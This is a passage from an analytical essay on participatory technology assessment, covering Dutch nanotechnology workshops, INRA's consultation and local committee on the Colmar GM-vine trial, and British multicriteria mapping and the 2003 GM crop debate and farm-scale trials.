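| Told colleagues a different story about the technology | Over 70% |
| Thought differently about working with others | About 50% |
| Had started something new | A few people |

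These are good results for an exercise that took each participant about a day, but they are self-reported, and van Merkerk had no comparison group of non-participants. Almost nobody acted afterwards, and no insider and outsider started anything together, even though 98% had asked for follow-up activities on the day. One scientist was full of plans on the train home but then went back to the usual work. Van Merkerk also found hardly any sign of anticipation, meaning that few participants had begun to think further ahead.

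*Tailoring CTA for emerging technologies* (Van Merkerk and Smits, 2008) presents the method as a way to bypass the Collingridge dilemma. The thesis makes a more modest claim and reports that the exercise brought no major change in how people worked.

Van Merkerk observed that people in the insider workshops argued at length about whether the devices were technically feasible. In the mixed workshops, scientists answered outsiders' questions by saying that technology was not the problem. Van Merkerk suspects that they would have hedged such statements in the laboratory. So the health insurer and the doctors, who most needed to hear the doubts, heard a more confident forecast than the experts gave each other.

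The other observation is that one argument took up a third of an insider workshop. Someone presented a scenario in which complex devices would transform health care, and another participant objected that existing technology could already do what the scenario promised. This was a dissenting future with reasons behind it, but Van Merkerk counted the argument as inefficient because both sides repeated themselves and other topics went undiscussed. That workshop also had the weakest effects, with only about 40% of its participants taking more into account afterwards. Van Merkerk therefore recommends mixed groups that vote on issues, partly because they are less likely to get into long disputes.

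That advice makes sense if the aim is to broaden as many people's outlook as possible in an afternoon, but it is less useful for finding out who is right. One participant did learn from the argument that simple and complex devices succeed for different reasons, and a facilitator could have asked both sides what evidence would settle the matter.

### Drug delivery

Te Kulve's workshop was about nanotechnology that carries a drug to the diseased part of the body, which could make treatment more effective and reduce side effects. Market researchers had forecast that sales would grow from $1 billion in 2010 to $136 billion in 2021, but development had stalled in what te Kulve calls a waiting game. Large pharmaceutical companies wanted clinical proof before they invested, and the researchers and small firms needed the large companies' money to get that proof.

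Te Kulve wrote three scenarios:

- Two groups of researchers compete. One makes small improvements to carriers with a known safety record, while the other tries to combine diagnosis and treatment in one product. Worries about the risks of nanotechnology help to bring the ambitious group down.
- A broad platform of researchers, doctors and companies draws up criteria for deciding which medicines should go forward. Critics complain that the criteria shut out promising ideas too early.
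- Patient organisations join with institutes and firms to demand cancer drugs with fewer side effects. Different cancers turn out to need different carriers, the markets look small, and the disappointed patient groups start pressing for treatments for their own diseases.

Two trade associations helped with the invitations, but no large pharmaceutical companies or clinicians came. Some doctors were too busy, and others doubted the value of nanotechnology and saw no reason to attend. The participants were from research institutes, suppliers of delivery systems, a drug development firm, a microsystems firm and a government organisation.

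The closest thing to a minority view on risk came in a short exchange about testing, in which both participants gave reasons. The government participant thought that drug approval would keep the risks under control, since regulators check toxicity, doctors control access, and the authorities already knew liposomes, the fatty capsules used in some medicines. A participant with experience of regulators wondered whether the existing tests were good enough even for liposomes, and suggested that better knowledge might lead the authorities to revise their procedures. The government participant replied that standards for nanotechnology should not be stricter than for anything else.

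Participants were less receptive to a warning about patients. Towards the end, the moderator brought up the scenario with the patient organisations and asked whether to involve such groups. Researchers and the government participant thought it too early, because the evidence was thin and the risks uncertain. Someone from a firm outside drug delivery warned that keeping quiet could repeat the history of biotechnology, with campaign groups left to guess what was happening and possibly rejecting the technology as a result. A researcher acknowledged the point but called it off topic and went back to clinical trials.

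Participants seem to have valued the afternoon. One said that people in the field were usually too busy to discuss its big problems. The supplier of delivery systems had thought of safety as its customers' responsibility. Afterwards, the supplier said that considering safety now helped the firm forecast sales, since doubts about safety could delay the customers' products. Te Kulve admits that it is hard to tell whether such insights make any difference later.

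### Who was missing, and what the scenarios could replace

No campaign group or trade union took part in either project. Van Merkerk's invitation list ranged from scientists to insurers but did not include critics. An organisation working for patients attended a mixed workshop, but no patients did, and van Merkerk noticed that other participants spoke confidently about what patients would want. Most of the people who might object were missing from the developers' meetings, as the engineers had been from the residents' meetings in Groningen.

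Scenarios are supposed to make up for some of this, but van Merkerk's could do so only to a limited extent, because participants wrote their own and every view in them came from somebody the project had already chosen to interview. Te Kulve's scenarios did include views that nobody in the room seems to have held, such as the disappointment of the patient groups. But worries about risk appear in them mainly as events that stop a project, which is how an enactor would see them anyway. A developer could learn from these scenarios that public concern is dangerous to a business without learning why anyone was concerned. A scenario meant to represent dissent would include the critics' evidence and the reply to it.

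The Dutch record is better than the Danish one. Van Merkerk taped the workshops, quoted the arguments in the thesis and sent all participants a report on the four discussions. Te Kulve published long anonymous quotations. Anonymity makes it easier for people to speak up, but outsiders then cannot tell which organisation holds a view and ask it for evidence.

A consensus conference addresses its report to parliament, but these workshops addressed their own participants, and nobody had a duty to respond to the concerns raised there. The person who called the warning about patients off topic was in effect the decision-maker.

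### What later evidence showed

The optimists' expectations for drug delivery have held up well so far. In 2018 American and European regulators approved patisiran, a drug that travels in tiny fatty particles, and the main mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 use similar particles. People have received billions of doses of these vaccines, and severe allergic reactions are rare. Large companies became involved on this scale because of a pandemic, which none of the three scenarios included. The participant who questioned the tests also raised a valid concern, since the American drug regulator issued special guidance on medicines containing nanomaterials in 2022.

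The evidence on other nanomaterials is more worrying. In 2008 researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused inflammation like that caused by asbestos, and in 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed one type as possibly carcinogenic to humans. In 2022 the European Union banned titanium dioxide, a white colouring that contains some nanoparticles, from food because its experts could not rule out damage to DNA. Neither workshop dealt with these materials. The people most exposed to nanotubes are those who make and handle them, and as with asbestos, nobody represented them. Whether nanotubes have harmed these workers is still unknown, which is not reassuring because asbestos diseases took a long time to appear.

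The participant who doubted the need for complex chips also has some support. When millions of people tested themselves for COVID-19 at home, they mostly used paper strips like those in a pregnancy test. Concern about genetic privacy has proved justified, though not because of chips. In 2023 hackers obtained data on about 6.9 million customers of 23andMe, which tests DNA from saliva that customers send by post.

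### Can an assessor who needs developers be frank?

CTA organisers depend on developers to give interviews, explain the technology and turn up. Nanotechnology programmes also funded these projects. An organiser in that position could soften dissent without falsifying any record, by choosing topics and guests that developers are comfortable with.

There are some signs of this. Te Kulve advises organisers to appeal to the interests of potential participants, and gives a better chance of market success as an example of a desirable outcome. Van Merkerk thought the timing of the lab-on-a-chip exercise was good because scientists were already looking for a way to get products to market, and later wrote an article with a participant who was a professor in the field. This doesn't prove that either researcher held anything back, and both published awkward details about their own workshops.

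Arie Rip, who helped to found CTA, replies in his article with te Kulve that the organiser's goal is to make the people involved think harder about what they are doing and how it affects others, not to realise or criticise a technology. Participants then promote or oppose the technology as they see fit. An organiser who gives no verdict cannot slant one to please developers, and developers have less reason to stay away from a meeting that will not end in a judgement on them.

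Schot also insists that "constructive" does not mean avoiding conflict. He expects CTA to bring some controversies forward. He warns that attempts to settle them often discourage reflection, because they separate technical facts from assumptions about society and leave out alternatives that don't use the technology.

The reply deals with bias in the conclusions but not with bias in who was invited. People can reflect only on what they hear, and a developer who has spent an afternoon with an insurer will think more about insurers. Critics and developers can work together. In te Kulve and Rip's own example, the chemical company DuPont drew up a risk framework for nanomaterials with the campaign group Environmental Defense, although Monsanto had refused to discuss its GM products with such groups. If critics or sceptics decline to come, the organiser can interview them and put their reasons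 in the scenarios. Te Kulve already knew that some doctors thought little of nanotechnology, and could have asked them to write the case against it.

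## The French working group on genetically modified vines

The Dutch nanotechnology workshops attracted hardly any critics, and nobody had to respond to what people said there. A French exercise in 2002 tried to fix both problems. The Institut national de la recherche agronomique (INRA), France's public institute for agricultural research, had to decide whether to plant genetically modified vines outdoors. It asked 14 people with very different outlooks for advice and promised in advance to explain its decision in writing.

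### The abandoned trial in Champagne

Growers usually graft a scion, the upper part of the vine that bears the grapes, onto a rootstock, the roots of another variety. Nematodes, tiny worms in the soil, spread grapevine fanleaf virus from vine to vine as they feed on the roots. The disease is often lethal and has no cure, and by 2001 regulators were withdrawing the chemicals that kill nematodes because they were too toxic.

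Researchers at INRA and other laboratories tried to make rootstocks resistant by inserting a gene from the virus. The scion would stay unmodified, so growers could in principle make non-GM wine from its grapes. In 1996 they planted some of these vines in infected soil in Champagne. Three of the 18 modified rootstocks resisted the virus well, according to *Avis sur le dossier B/FR/09.11.01* (Pagès, Leguay and colleagues, 2010), a French scientific committee's opinion on a later trial. The modified rootstocks seemed to delay infection by at least three years.

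In December 1999 the satirical weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* revealed the trial under the headline "Transgenic bubbles in champagne". LVMH, the parent company of the producer Moët & Chandon, destroyed the vines overnight, and the company's researchers offered the plant material to INRA. The offer put INRA in an awkward position, because many people in the wine trade feared for the image of French wine, and critics had been questioning since the summer of 1999 whether public researchers should run GM field trials.

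INRA's new management thought people outside science should have a say in its research programmes. In January 2001 it turned to a team of its own social scientists, who had studied the French citizens' conference of 1998. The team's first account of what followed is Joly, Marris and Bertrand (2004), in *Debating on scientific and technical choices*.

### Choosing people by outlook

The team adapted interactive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers had devised in the 1980s. In this method, a small mixed group reworks a question in its own terms, hears the experts it asks for and writes a report. Bertrand, Joly and Marris (2005) explain in *L'expérience française d'évaluation technologique interactive des recherches sur les vignes transgéniques* that they preferred this to a citizens' conference. The two training weekends of a citizens' conference largely determine what the panel will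 ask, whereas this group could choose what to explore. The team also wanted to inform a particular decision rather than start a national debate.

In the Netherlands, such groups consist of people involved with the technology, from the laboratory to the final user. The French team also included lay people. Its group had four lay people, six wine professionals and four researchers from INRA and elsewhere.

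To choose the group's members, the team held long interviews from September 2001 to March 2002 with growers, researchers, members of consumer and environmental associations, and people with no connection to the subject. It asked them what makes a good wine, what they thought of genetic modification and of science, and how they felt about INRA and the exercise itself. It then sorted them by their answers into what it called "world visions" and invited people from across the range. The wine professionals held no union office and were included because they knew the constraints of the trade from daily work.

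The team avoided delegates because an organisation's official position leaves its spokesperson little room to negotiate. A grower who speaks only for himself can admit a doubt or change his mind. The drawback, which became important later, is that nobody outside the room has authorised him to do so, and an organisation without a delegate has little reason to accept the result.

INRA was itself a party to the GM dispute, and it was paying its own employees to organise the consultation. The team therefore negotiated terms, and published them in May 2002:

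- The team had to deliver a report by the group, but was free to choose the members and the working methods.
- INRA would make the group's report public.
- INRA's director general could reject the advice, but had to publish a written explanation of how she read the report, how she saw the context and what she had decided.
- A committee of outside social scientists would assess the whole operation, up to and including the announcement of the decision.

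The third rule leaves the decision-maker's power intact but makes it harder to ignore an objection quietly. None of the Danish or Dutch exercises had a rule like it.

### One report with two positions

The group met for seven days between April and September 2002. INRA had asked it whether to plant the modified rootstocks in a field at Colmar, in Alsace. The members began by rewording the question, and they discussed four subjects: the symbolic value of wine, different ways of growing vines, the economics and politics, and the state of research on vines, GM or not.

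Widening the question beyond the trial affected what the group found. Its members thought the public did not clearly distinguish cheap everyday wines from fine wines, so modifying the vines used for the former could hurt sales of the latter. They recommended developing several methods against vine diseases to suit different kinds of grower. They also regretted that INRA's research was fragmented and did not sufficiently cover how a vine interacts with its surroundings. Growers disagreed about how much damage fanleaf does, and asking only about the trial would have assumed that a remedy was needed.

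The members agreed fairly well on all this, but not on the trial. Some supported it under restrictive conditions. Others opposed it even if INRA met those conditions, because the trial would be "a sign to society that the door is open" to GM vines and could blur the image of wine. The group included both positions in its report, with the reasons for each.

Several members said afterwards that the division was probably a caricature. It had emerged only in the last phase of drafting, when there was no time to discuss it or for members to state their individual positions. Some thought in hindsight that their views lay along a continuum. Some supporters and some opponents of the trial accepted arguments from the other side.

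Bertrand and colleagues think that the approaching deadline pushed the group towards unanimity on some points and suddenly hardened opposition on others. The push towards unanimity resembles the late-night drafting of the Danish panels. The hardening shows that a group allowed to record a split may still not record it accurately. Some weeks before the end, the organisers could have asked each member which conditions would make the trial acceptable and which opposing arguments seemed sound. The published accounts of the split give each side's reasons but not the number of people who held each view.

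Even so, this is a better record than that of the 1998 French panel, which mentioned that "part of the panel" wanted a moratorium. INRA could see that the opponents were worried about what would come after the trial and would not have been reassured by better safety measures in the field.

### INRA's reply

INRA received the report on 11 September 2002 and announced its decisions on 20 January 2003. It would run the trial at Colmar for five years if ministers authorised it, and a local committee would discuss the protocol and follow the work. INRA would limit GM vine trials to plant health, and would not develop a GM vine for use unless the wine profession clearly asked for one. It also promised a joint committee of scientists and wine professionals to propose directions for future vine research, starting with diseases.

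INRA's reply addressed the fear that a trial would lead to the use of GM vines by promising that growers would decide whether to use them. But Bertrand and colleagues took the split to mean that not everyone trusted INRA to keep research separate from its applications. A promise from INRA was unlikely to satisfy people who lacked that trust.

The timing of a newspaper article also hurt the exercise. On 23 September, twelve days after receiving the report, INRA's president and director general defended open-field trials of GM plants in *Libération*. France Nature Environnement, a federation of environmental groups, protested that the article closed a debate that had hardly begun. Inf'OGM, a citizens' group that monitors GM crops, published the protest as *Quelle finalité pour les essais d'OGM en plein champ ?* (2002). INRA's heads may still have had an open mind about the vines, but outsiders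 could not know that. The terms required INRA to explain its decision but did not stop its heads from campaigning in the meantime.

### The winegrower's question

The local monitoring committee first met in spring 2003. Its members included Alsace winegrowers, a consumers' association, a nature protection society, the farmers' union Confédération paysanne, state officials, local politicians and a neighbour of the site. Lemaire, Moneyron and Masson (2010), who describe the committee's work in *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*, were researchers on the INRA side, so their praise for it calls for some caution.

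At the first meeting a winegrower asked whether a nematode boring into a modified root could absorb a gene and spread it. The researcher in charge of the trial replied that this was impossible and "scientifically it makes no sense". The president of INRA's Colmar centre, who was chairing, then stepped in to say the committee would listen to everything, whoever was speaking, and try to design research that might answer the questions people raised.

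INRA later buried a porous membrane 1.8 metres under the plot to hold back roots and nematodes. It also planned a strip of bare soil around the vines, since these nematodes feed almost only on vines and fig trees. Its researchers developed a way to analyse the virus inside a single nematode.

None of this showed that the winegrower was right about genes, since the membrane keeps the nematodes in regardless of what they might carry. A more plausible version of the worry is that the virus picks up part of the inserted gene and a nematode carries the altered virus away. Pagès and colleagues could not rule out such a recombination, although earlier work on the modified rootstocks had found no example, and they judged an altered virus unlikely to spread from the site. The researcher's dismissal would have excluded a question that the scientific committee later considered worth a careful answer.

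No vineyard in the official Alsace wine area would take the trial, so it had to be on INRA's own land, which was free of the virus. The trial therefore needed 40 cubic metres of infected soil from elsewhere, which meant finding a grower willing to admit that his vines were diseased. To avoid any association with wine, the committee chose a scion that Alsace growers do not use, whose downy leaves look white in the sun. It also decided to remove the flower heads from all 1,588 vines, only 70 of which had modified rootstocks. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the committee proposed more than half of the experiments in the final application.

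### What can pass from the rootstock to the grapes

In 2004 and again in 2006, the committee asked whether genes could move between rootstock and scion. Growers had their own reasons for asking, since some still suspected, after decades of grafting onto hybrid rootstocks, that the roots affected the quality of the wine. In 2008 Jean Masson of INRA Colmar told the newspaper *Les Échos* that researchers had once thought gene transfer between rootstock and scion impossible but no longer ruled it out.

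A 2009 experiment on tobacco by Sandra Stegemann and Ralph Bock provided support. The review *Horizontal Gene Transfers in Plants* describes how they grafted together two tobacco lines, each with its own antibiotic resistance gene and fluorescent marker. They then isolated cells from the graft site and exposed them to both antibiotics. Some cells survived and glowed in both colours, so genetic material must have crossed from one plant's cells into the other's.

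This showed, as Lemaire and colleagues say, that the committee had asked a serious question, but not that inserted genes get into grapes. Another review, *Molecular Responses during Plant Grafting and Its Regulation by Auxins, Cytokinins, and Gibberellins*, reports that the transfer was confined to the graft site. In a later study with the same kind of selection, *Horizontal genome transfer by cell-to-cell travel of whole organelles*, researchers had to cut out the graft and regrow shoots from the surviving cells to obtain whole plants with both sets of genes. Nobody does this in a vineyard, and the plants were tobacco, not vines.

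Modified roots make RNA and proteins that can travel in the sap, and tobacco research at INRA's Versailles centre had shown in 1997 that a signal from an inserted gene can pass through a graft. Pagès and colleagues therefore thought it likely that some of the RNA or proteins would reach the scions at Colmar. INRA's tests had found none, but the committee considered the protein test too insensitive because the sap-carrying tissue in which the protein would travel made up only 2 to 3% of the samples.

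Later work supports this distinction. *Agrobacterium-Mediated Transformation of Tree Fruit Crops* reports that researchers working on sweet cherry detected small RNAs from a modified rootstock in the unmodified scion, but not the longer RNA copied from an inserted gene. *Transgenic and genome-edited fruits* reports that two proteins from modified grapevine rootstocks moved into the scions and protected them from disease. So "non-GM grapes" fairly describes the scion's genes, but products of the modification could still reach the fruit. That would not necessarily be harmful, and Pagès and colleagues pointed out that people already eat the virus protein in grapes from infected vines.

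In August 2010, Guy Kastler of the Confédération paysanne accused INRA of never telling the working group or the monitoring committee about the 1997 results. His statement appears on the site of the French Green party (EELV) as *OGM VIGNE*. It is the only evidence for the charge, though the results did come from INRA. If he is right, the two groups had to discover for themselves a question that INRA could have raised at the start.

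Kastler also objected, correctly, that cutting off the flowers made it impossible to test whether anything reached the grapes or the wine. The committee had protected the image of Alsace wine but lost evidence that might have answered its own question.

### Protest and the end of the trial

Eleven organisations, including Greenpeace, the Confédération paysanne and France Nature Environnement, denounced the working group in February 2003 as a programme for manipulating opinion. They had wanted a public debate that included their representatives, which choosing members by outlook ruled out. The Confédération paysanne's *Vignes transgéniques INRA* (2003) called it a "sham debate" among 14 hand-picked people behind closed doors. According to Kastler's *Débat sur la reprise des essais OGM-Vigne par l'INRA* (2002), INRA had declined in December 2002 to back the organisations' request for a public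 debate leading to decisions in parliament.

The charge of manipulation seems too strong for the group itself, since a rigged panel is unlikely to have produced a reasoned case against the trial. But the complaint about who was absent is sound. Members of environmental associations had been interviewed for the selection, but no association could argue its case in the group or get a response to its arguments there.

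The trial's legal position was also weaker than the years of discussion suggested. Ministers authorised it in June 2005, and France Nature Environnement challenged the authorisation in court. On 7 September 2009 Pierre Azelvandre, a biologist who had campaigned against GM crops for years, cut through the 70 modified vines and went to the police. *Essai vignes OGM à Colmar* (Furet, 2009) reports that an administrative court in Strasbourg annulled the authorisation three weeks later. European law required reports on any effects that appeared after the trial, and the ministry had not asked INRA for them. The lawsuit exposed a gap in the monitoring that neither the official experts nor the local committee had closed.

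The local committee voted unanimously for restarting the trial, although most of its members opposed GM crops. The roots were still alive, so INRA grafted new scions onto them, and in May 2010 the government extended permission to 2014. Early on 15 August 2010, more than 60 activists uprooted the vines, this time leaving nothing to graft onto. Lemaire and colleagues added an account of this to their article, which was then in press. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, confirms that this was the second destruction of the trial and that only one open-air GM experiment remained in France.

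The activists' reasons had little to do with the protocol the committee had worked on for years. Meunier (2010), in *Des pieds de vigne GM « neutralisés »*, describes a dispute over patents and over what public money should pay for. Monsanto had warned the researchers in the 1990s that they would need a licence to sell such vines. The working group had discussed economics, but INRA had asked the local committee to supervise a trial, and the committee had no authority to decide whether INRA should do this kind of research.

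The activists' trials lasted most of a decade. An appeal court acquitted 54 of them in 2014, finding that the authorities had not properly assessed the environmental risk. France's highest court overturned that ruling, and in June 2019 a court in Nancy found them guilty but imposed no penalty, according to Noisette's *Vigne OGM* (2019).

### Effects on the research and on the dispute

Inside INRA, the exercise led to a limit on the purpose of GM vine trials and to a local committee that redesigned the experiment. The committee also started research on controlling nematodes by leaving infected land fallow. Organic winegrowers, who had been among the firmest in denying that fanleaf was a problem, asked to join. The joint committee on vine research took longer because the profession could not agree on who should represent it.

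Bertrand and colleagues concede that the group's work had hardly any effect on the public dispute about GM crops. Newspapers mostly reported that INRA was going to resume the trial. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that an independent organiser such as the Danish Board of Technology might have had more credibility, though INRA might then have learned less. *Interactive Technology Assessment in the Real World*, a later analysis of the case, treats such exercises as one more arena in a controversy. The evidence fits this view better than the hope that a group of 14 people can settle a controversy for everyone else.

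It is impossible to tell whether the opponents in the working group were right that the trial would lead to GM vines. None followed from it, but activists had destroyed the trial. It also ended too soon to show whether the rootstocks resist the virus in Alsace, because vines take several years to become infected.

The group's members largely agreed that several methods of control should be developed, and this advice has held up better. In 2010 INRA's communications director admitted to Meunier that the GM route looked like a dead end. By then Alain Bouquet, an INRA researcher in Montpellier, had bred a resistant rootstock by ordinary crossing, and the French vine and wine institute was already propagating it for growers.

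## Multicriteria mapping of genetically modified crops in Britain

The French working group split while writing its joint report. Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex and Sue Mayer, director of the campaign group GeneWatch UK, had already tried a method that doesn't need one. In multicriteria mapping, each participant scores a set of options on their own criteria, usually in a private interview, and the researchers keep the results separate. Stirling and Mayer first used it in 1998 and 1999 to compare ways of growing oilseed rape, including GM ones. They published the results in *Rethinking risk* (1999) and then in a journal article, *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (2001).

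Earlier, in 1997, Stirling had compared 32 major studies that put a price on the harm done by modern coal power. The estimates differed so much that he needed a logarithmic scale to fit them on one chart. Some studies counted global warming and others left it out. Someone who read only one of them would not have known how much the answer depended on such choices.

### How an interview works

An interview takes two to three hours in the current version of the method, which Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025) describe in the *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*. The interview has five steps, and the participant can go back to an earlier one at any time.

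1. **Options.** The researchers define a few core options that everyone must judge. Each participant can add others.
2. **Criteria.** The participant names the things that make an option better or worse, such as cost or effects on wildlife. The interviewer suggests examples only if the participant is stuck.
3. **Scores.** The participant gives each option two scores on each criterion, a pessimistic one and an optimistic one. The interviewer asks what would make each of them come true and writes down the answer.
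4. **Weights.** The participant decides how much each criterion matters.
5. **Review.** The software shows how the options compare overall, and the participant checks that the picture matches their own view.

Each participant has to apply every criterion to every option, so someone who worries about what GM crops do to wildlife must also assess what ordinary farming does to it. Participants can also rule out an option on principle, for example because they consider it unethical or illegal, however well it scores on everything else.

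Weights are meant to reflect how much the gap between the best and worst options matters on each criterion, not how important the criterion is in general. Someone who cares more about health than money can still give cost the larger weight if the options differ greatly in cost but barely in their effects on health.

Participants who dislike the result can adjust the weights until their preferred option ranks first. Coburn and colleagues allow this, and tell the interviewer to ask for the reason and record it. Participants gain little from this when nobody combines their results, but it makes a map evidence of what people think and why, rather than independent evidence about the crops.

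### The arithmetic

The software calculates an overall figure for each option, which the method calls its rank:

rank = sum, over all criteria, of (weight × score)

The weights add up to 1. "Rank" here means a total, not a first or second place, and a higher total is better.

Suppose two people compare GM and organic crops on two criteria and agree on all the scores. A high score on cost means the crop is cheap to grow.

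| Option | Environment | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GM | 10 to 60 | 80 to 90 |
| Organic | 70 to 90 | 30 to 50 |

Person A weights the environment at 0.7 and cost at 0.3. For A, the pessimistic rank of GM crops is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 31, and the optimistic rank is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 = 69. Person B weights the environment at 0.2 and cost at 0.8.

| Option | Person A | Person B | Average of the two midpoints |
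|---|---|---|---|
| GM | 31 to 69 | 66 to 84 | 62.5 |
| Organic | 58 to 78 | 38 to 58 | 58 |

The average favours GM crops, so a reader who saw only the last column would not learn that A prefers organic ones. A's ranges for the two crops overlap, so GM crops could score higher for A if their environmental effects turned out to be close to the best A thinks possible. Field research might therefore change A's preference. For B, GM crops score higher in their worst case than organic crops do in their best case, so research could change B's preference only by showing that B's scores were wrong.

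The average also depends on how the scores are scaled. Before applying the weights, the software rescales the scores on each criterion so that the worst becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. Neither person's judgments have changed, and A still prefers organic crops while B still prefers GM ones. But on a scale of 0 to 100, the average lead of GM crops grows from 4.5 points to about 16.

### What the participants thought

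The food company Unilever paid for the original study, and the researchers consulted the environmental organisation Green Alliance and other environmental and consumer groups. This mixture made it harder to accuse either GeneWatch or Unilever of fixing the result, but whoever chose the participants and the core options still influenced it.

Twelve specialists from government, universities, industry and campaign groups took part. The core options were organic farming, integrated pest management (which tries to use fewer chemicals), conventional intensive farming, and GM oilseed rape under three sets of rules. The participants added 18 options and named 117 criteria. Each participant, including those from government and industry, named at least one criterion that the official approval process did not cover.

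Some rankings held across most of the perspectives. A wide range of participants rated organic farming clearly better than GM crops for the environment. Organic farming also tended to rank highest when participants combined all their criteria, although this was more disputed. Only the government advisers preferred voluntary controls on GM crops to legal ones. Voluntary controls were government policy at the time, and a minister who consulted only these advisers would have been unlikely to learn that the government's position was a minority view.

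The participants disagreed mostly over which issues to include, how to define them and how to measure an option's performance, all of which the worked example leaves out. Differences in weights explained only part of the disagreement, and different views of the technical uncertainties were not the main cause either. A and B could negotiate a number between 0.2 and 0.7, but two people who have named different criteria cannot settle their disagreement that way, and averaging their totals would mix answers to different questions.

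The interviews also revealed agreement that had been hard to see in the public debate. One industry participant scored organic farming as high as any of the GM options. An opponent of GM crops conceded that some of them, at their best, might do as well as some non-GM methods at their worst. People on all sides liked the idea of keeping several kinds of farming instead of relying on one.

This record of disagreement is much fuller than the one a Danish panel or the French working group left, because it includes reasons for the extreme scores and does not depend on a draft written late at night. But the study involved no lay people, and the participants had little discussion with one another, so an opponent could state a reason without hearing the best reply to it. INRA had promised to respond in the case of its vines, but no minister had made such a promise here.

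Researchers have since tried to fill some of these gaps. The University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* page lists a study that combined the interviews with citizens' panels to consider the shortage of kidneys for transplant. Other studies covered obesity policy, the hydrogen economy and climate engineering. Hansen, one of the researchers who counted the false alarms, applied the method to nanotechnology regulation in Denmark. *Essential Features of Responsible Governance of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2016) recommended the method for comparing GM crops with the alternatives.

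### Opening up and closing down

In Stirling's terms, an assessment closes down choices when it ends in a single recommendation and makes every other view look unreasonable. It opens them up when it reports several defensible conclusions, along with the assumptions that lead to each.

Both experts and the public can open up or close down an assessment. A consensus conference closes it down if the citizens must agree on a text. A committee of scientists can open it up by saying, for example, that a crop looks safe if farmers follow the rules and much less safe if they don't. Stirling thinks both kinds of group should avoid a single prescription, since both can hide the assumptions behind it.

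The obvious objection is that ministers must either license a crop or refuse to, and ten separate charts do not settle which. Ministers can also choose the chart that supports the decision they prefer and ignore the other nine. The French campaigners who quoted half a sentence about a moratorium showed how easily results can be used selectively.

Coburn and colleagues accept that people will want a "bottom line", and their software can produce one by treating all participants as a single group. They warn against relying on it, partly because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. There is also the practical problem that somebody has to decide how many people to interview from industry and how many from campaign groups, and whether a well-informed opinion should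 count for more. Two extra industry participants in the original study could have moved an average without adding any evidence about oilseed rape.

Arrow's theorem shows that a society's choice depends partly on the rule for choosing, not that a society cannot choose. So the objection holds against an assessment that offers only a map, but not against one that also makes a recommendation. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, for example, sets one interest rate and publishes the names of the members who voted against it.

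The method has moved slightly in this direction. Its users can now produce a "merit order", a chart that shows how strongly participants as a whole lean towards each option, and can split it by group. A minister can then see both the overall order of preference and where groups differ from it. In one European example, the overall order was fairly similar across countries, but Greek participants liked the option of a protected market notably more than German, Spanish and British participants did.

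### The official debate and science review of 2003

Britain held a consensus conference on plant biotechnology in 1994. Its 16 lay members included a road sweeper and an airline pilot, according to *Consensus Conferences*. By 2002 the government had to decide whether to allow commercial GM crops, and it commissioned a public debate, a review of the science, and a study by the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit of the costs and benefits.

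The "GM Nation?" debate took place in June and July 2003. Its organisers counted more than 600 meetings, many in village halls and similar venues, and received nearly 37,000 feedback forms. More than half of the respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. Because the respondents had chosen to take part, the organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue, and this group met twice, two weeks apart. Its members began less certain but mostly became more doubtful as they learned more, although they also became readier to accept some possible benefits, such as medical ones.

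A panel under the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, reviewed the science, with Stirling as a member. In July 2003 it reported that the risk to health from the GM foods then on sale was very low. It found no scientific case for banning all GM crops or for approving all of them, and it considered the effect of weedkiller-resistant crops on farmland wildlife the most serious possible environmental problem. The panel left more options open than its critics might have expected, since it told ministers to expect different answers for different crops.

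The government asked the public about its concerns and scientists about risk, as if opinions about what matters came in only after the scientists had finished. Mayer and Stirling objected to this division in a 2004 journal article, which GMWatch, a website that campaigns against GM crops, republished as *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer*. A risk assessor has to decide at the outset whether to ask "Is this safe?" or "What would be safest?", and whether to assume that farmers will follow the instructions. "Those who choose the questions determine the answers", they wrote. People in the public debate had also complained that risk assessment was too narrow and that nobody was examining what GM crops were for.

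In multicriteria mapping, the same person deals with both facts and values, which shows how the two are connected. The 2003 debate mostly counted answers on a form. Supporters of GM crops were heavily outnumbered in it, and their reasons are harder to recover from the totals than the reasons of the one industry participant in the mapping who scored organic farming generously.

The official exercise did much better, though, in the reply it got from the government. In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told parliament the government's decision on each field-tested crop. She opposed growing GM beet and spring oilseed rape and agreed in principle to GM maize, subject to conditions. Three weeks later the manufacturer, Bayer, gave up on the maize, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic. The government did not impose the ban on all GM crops that the feedback forms had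 asked for, but it gave opponents reasons for its decision.

### What the farm-scale trials found

Beckett's decision rested mainly on the farm-scale evaluations, trials that ran from 2000 to 2002. For each crop, researchers split some 60 to 70 fields in two. The farmer grew a conventional variety on one half and a GM variety that could survive a powerful weedkiller on the other. The researchers wanted to find out how the change in spraying would affect wildlife.

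Results for the three spring-sown crops came out in October 2003, three months after the public debate had closed. GM beet and spring oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than the conventional varieties, because spraying on the GM crops was more effective and left fewer weeds and seeds for insects and birds to eat. GM maize was better for wildlife than conventional maize. Part of its advantage came from farmers' use of atrazine on the conventional crop, a harsh weedkiller that the European Union was about to withdraw. A later analysis found that the advantage would shrink without atrazine but not disappear.

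The trials supported the ecologists who had worried about farmland wildlife, a concern molecular biologists had tended to take less seriously. The trials did not support the view that GM crops are inherently bad for wildlife.

According to Mayer and Stirling's article, some scientists complained that the trials were designed to answer the wrong question. They said that the weedkiller caused the harm, not the inserted gene, and that the fair comparison was with a weedkiller-resistant variety produced by ordinary breeding. The critics were right about the cause, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a crop needs to know what farmers will do with it, and the gene is there so that farmers can spray differently. The critics' argument better supports giving conventionally bred resistant crops the same test, and Mayer and Stirling also thought it valid to ask about those crops.

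### The American review of 2016

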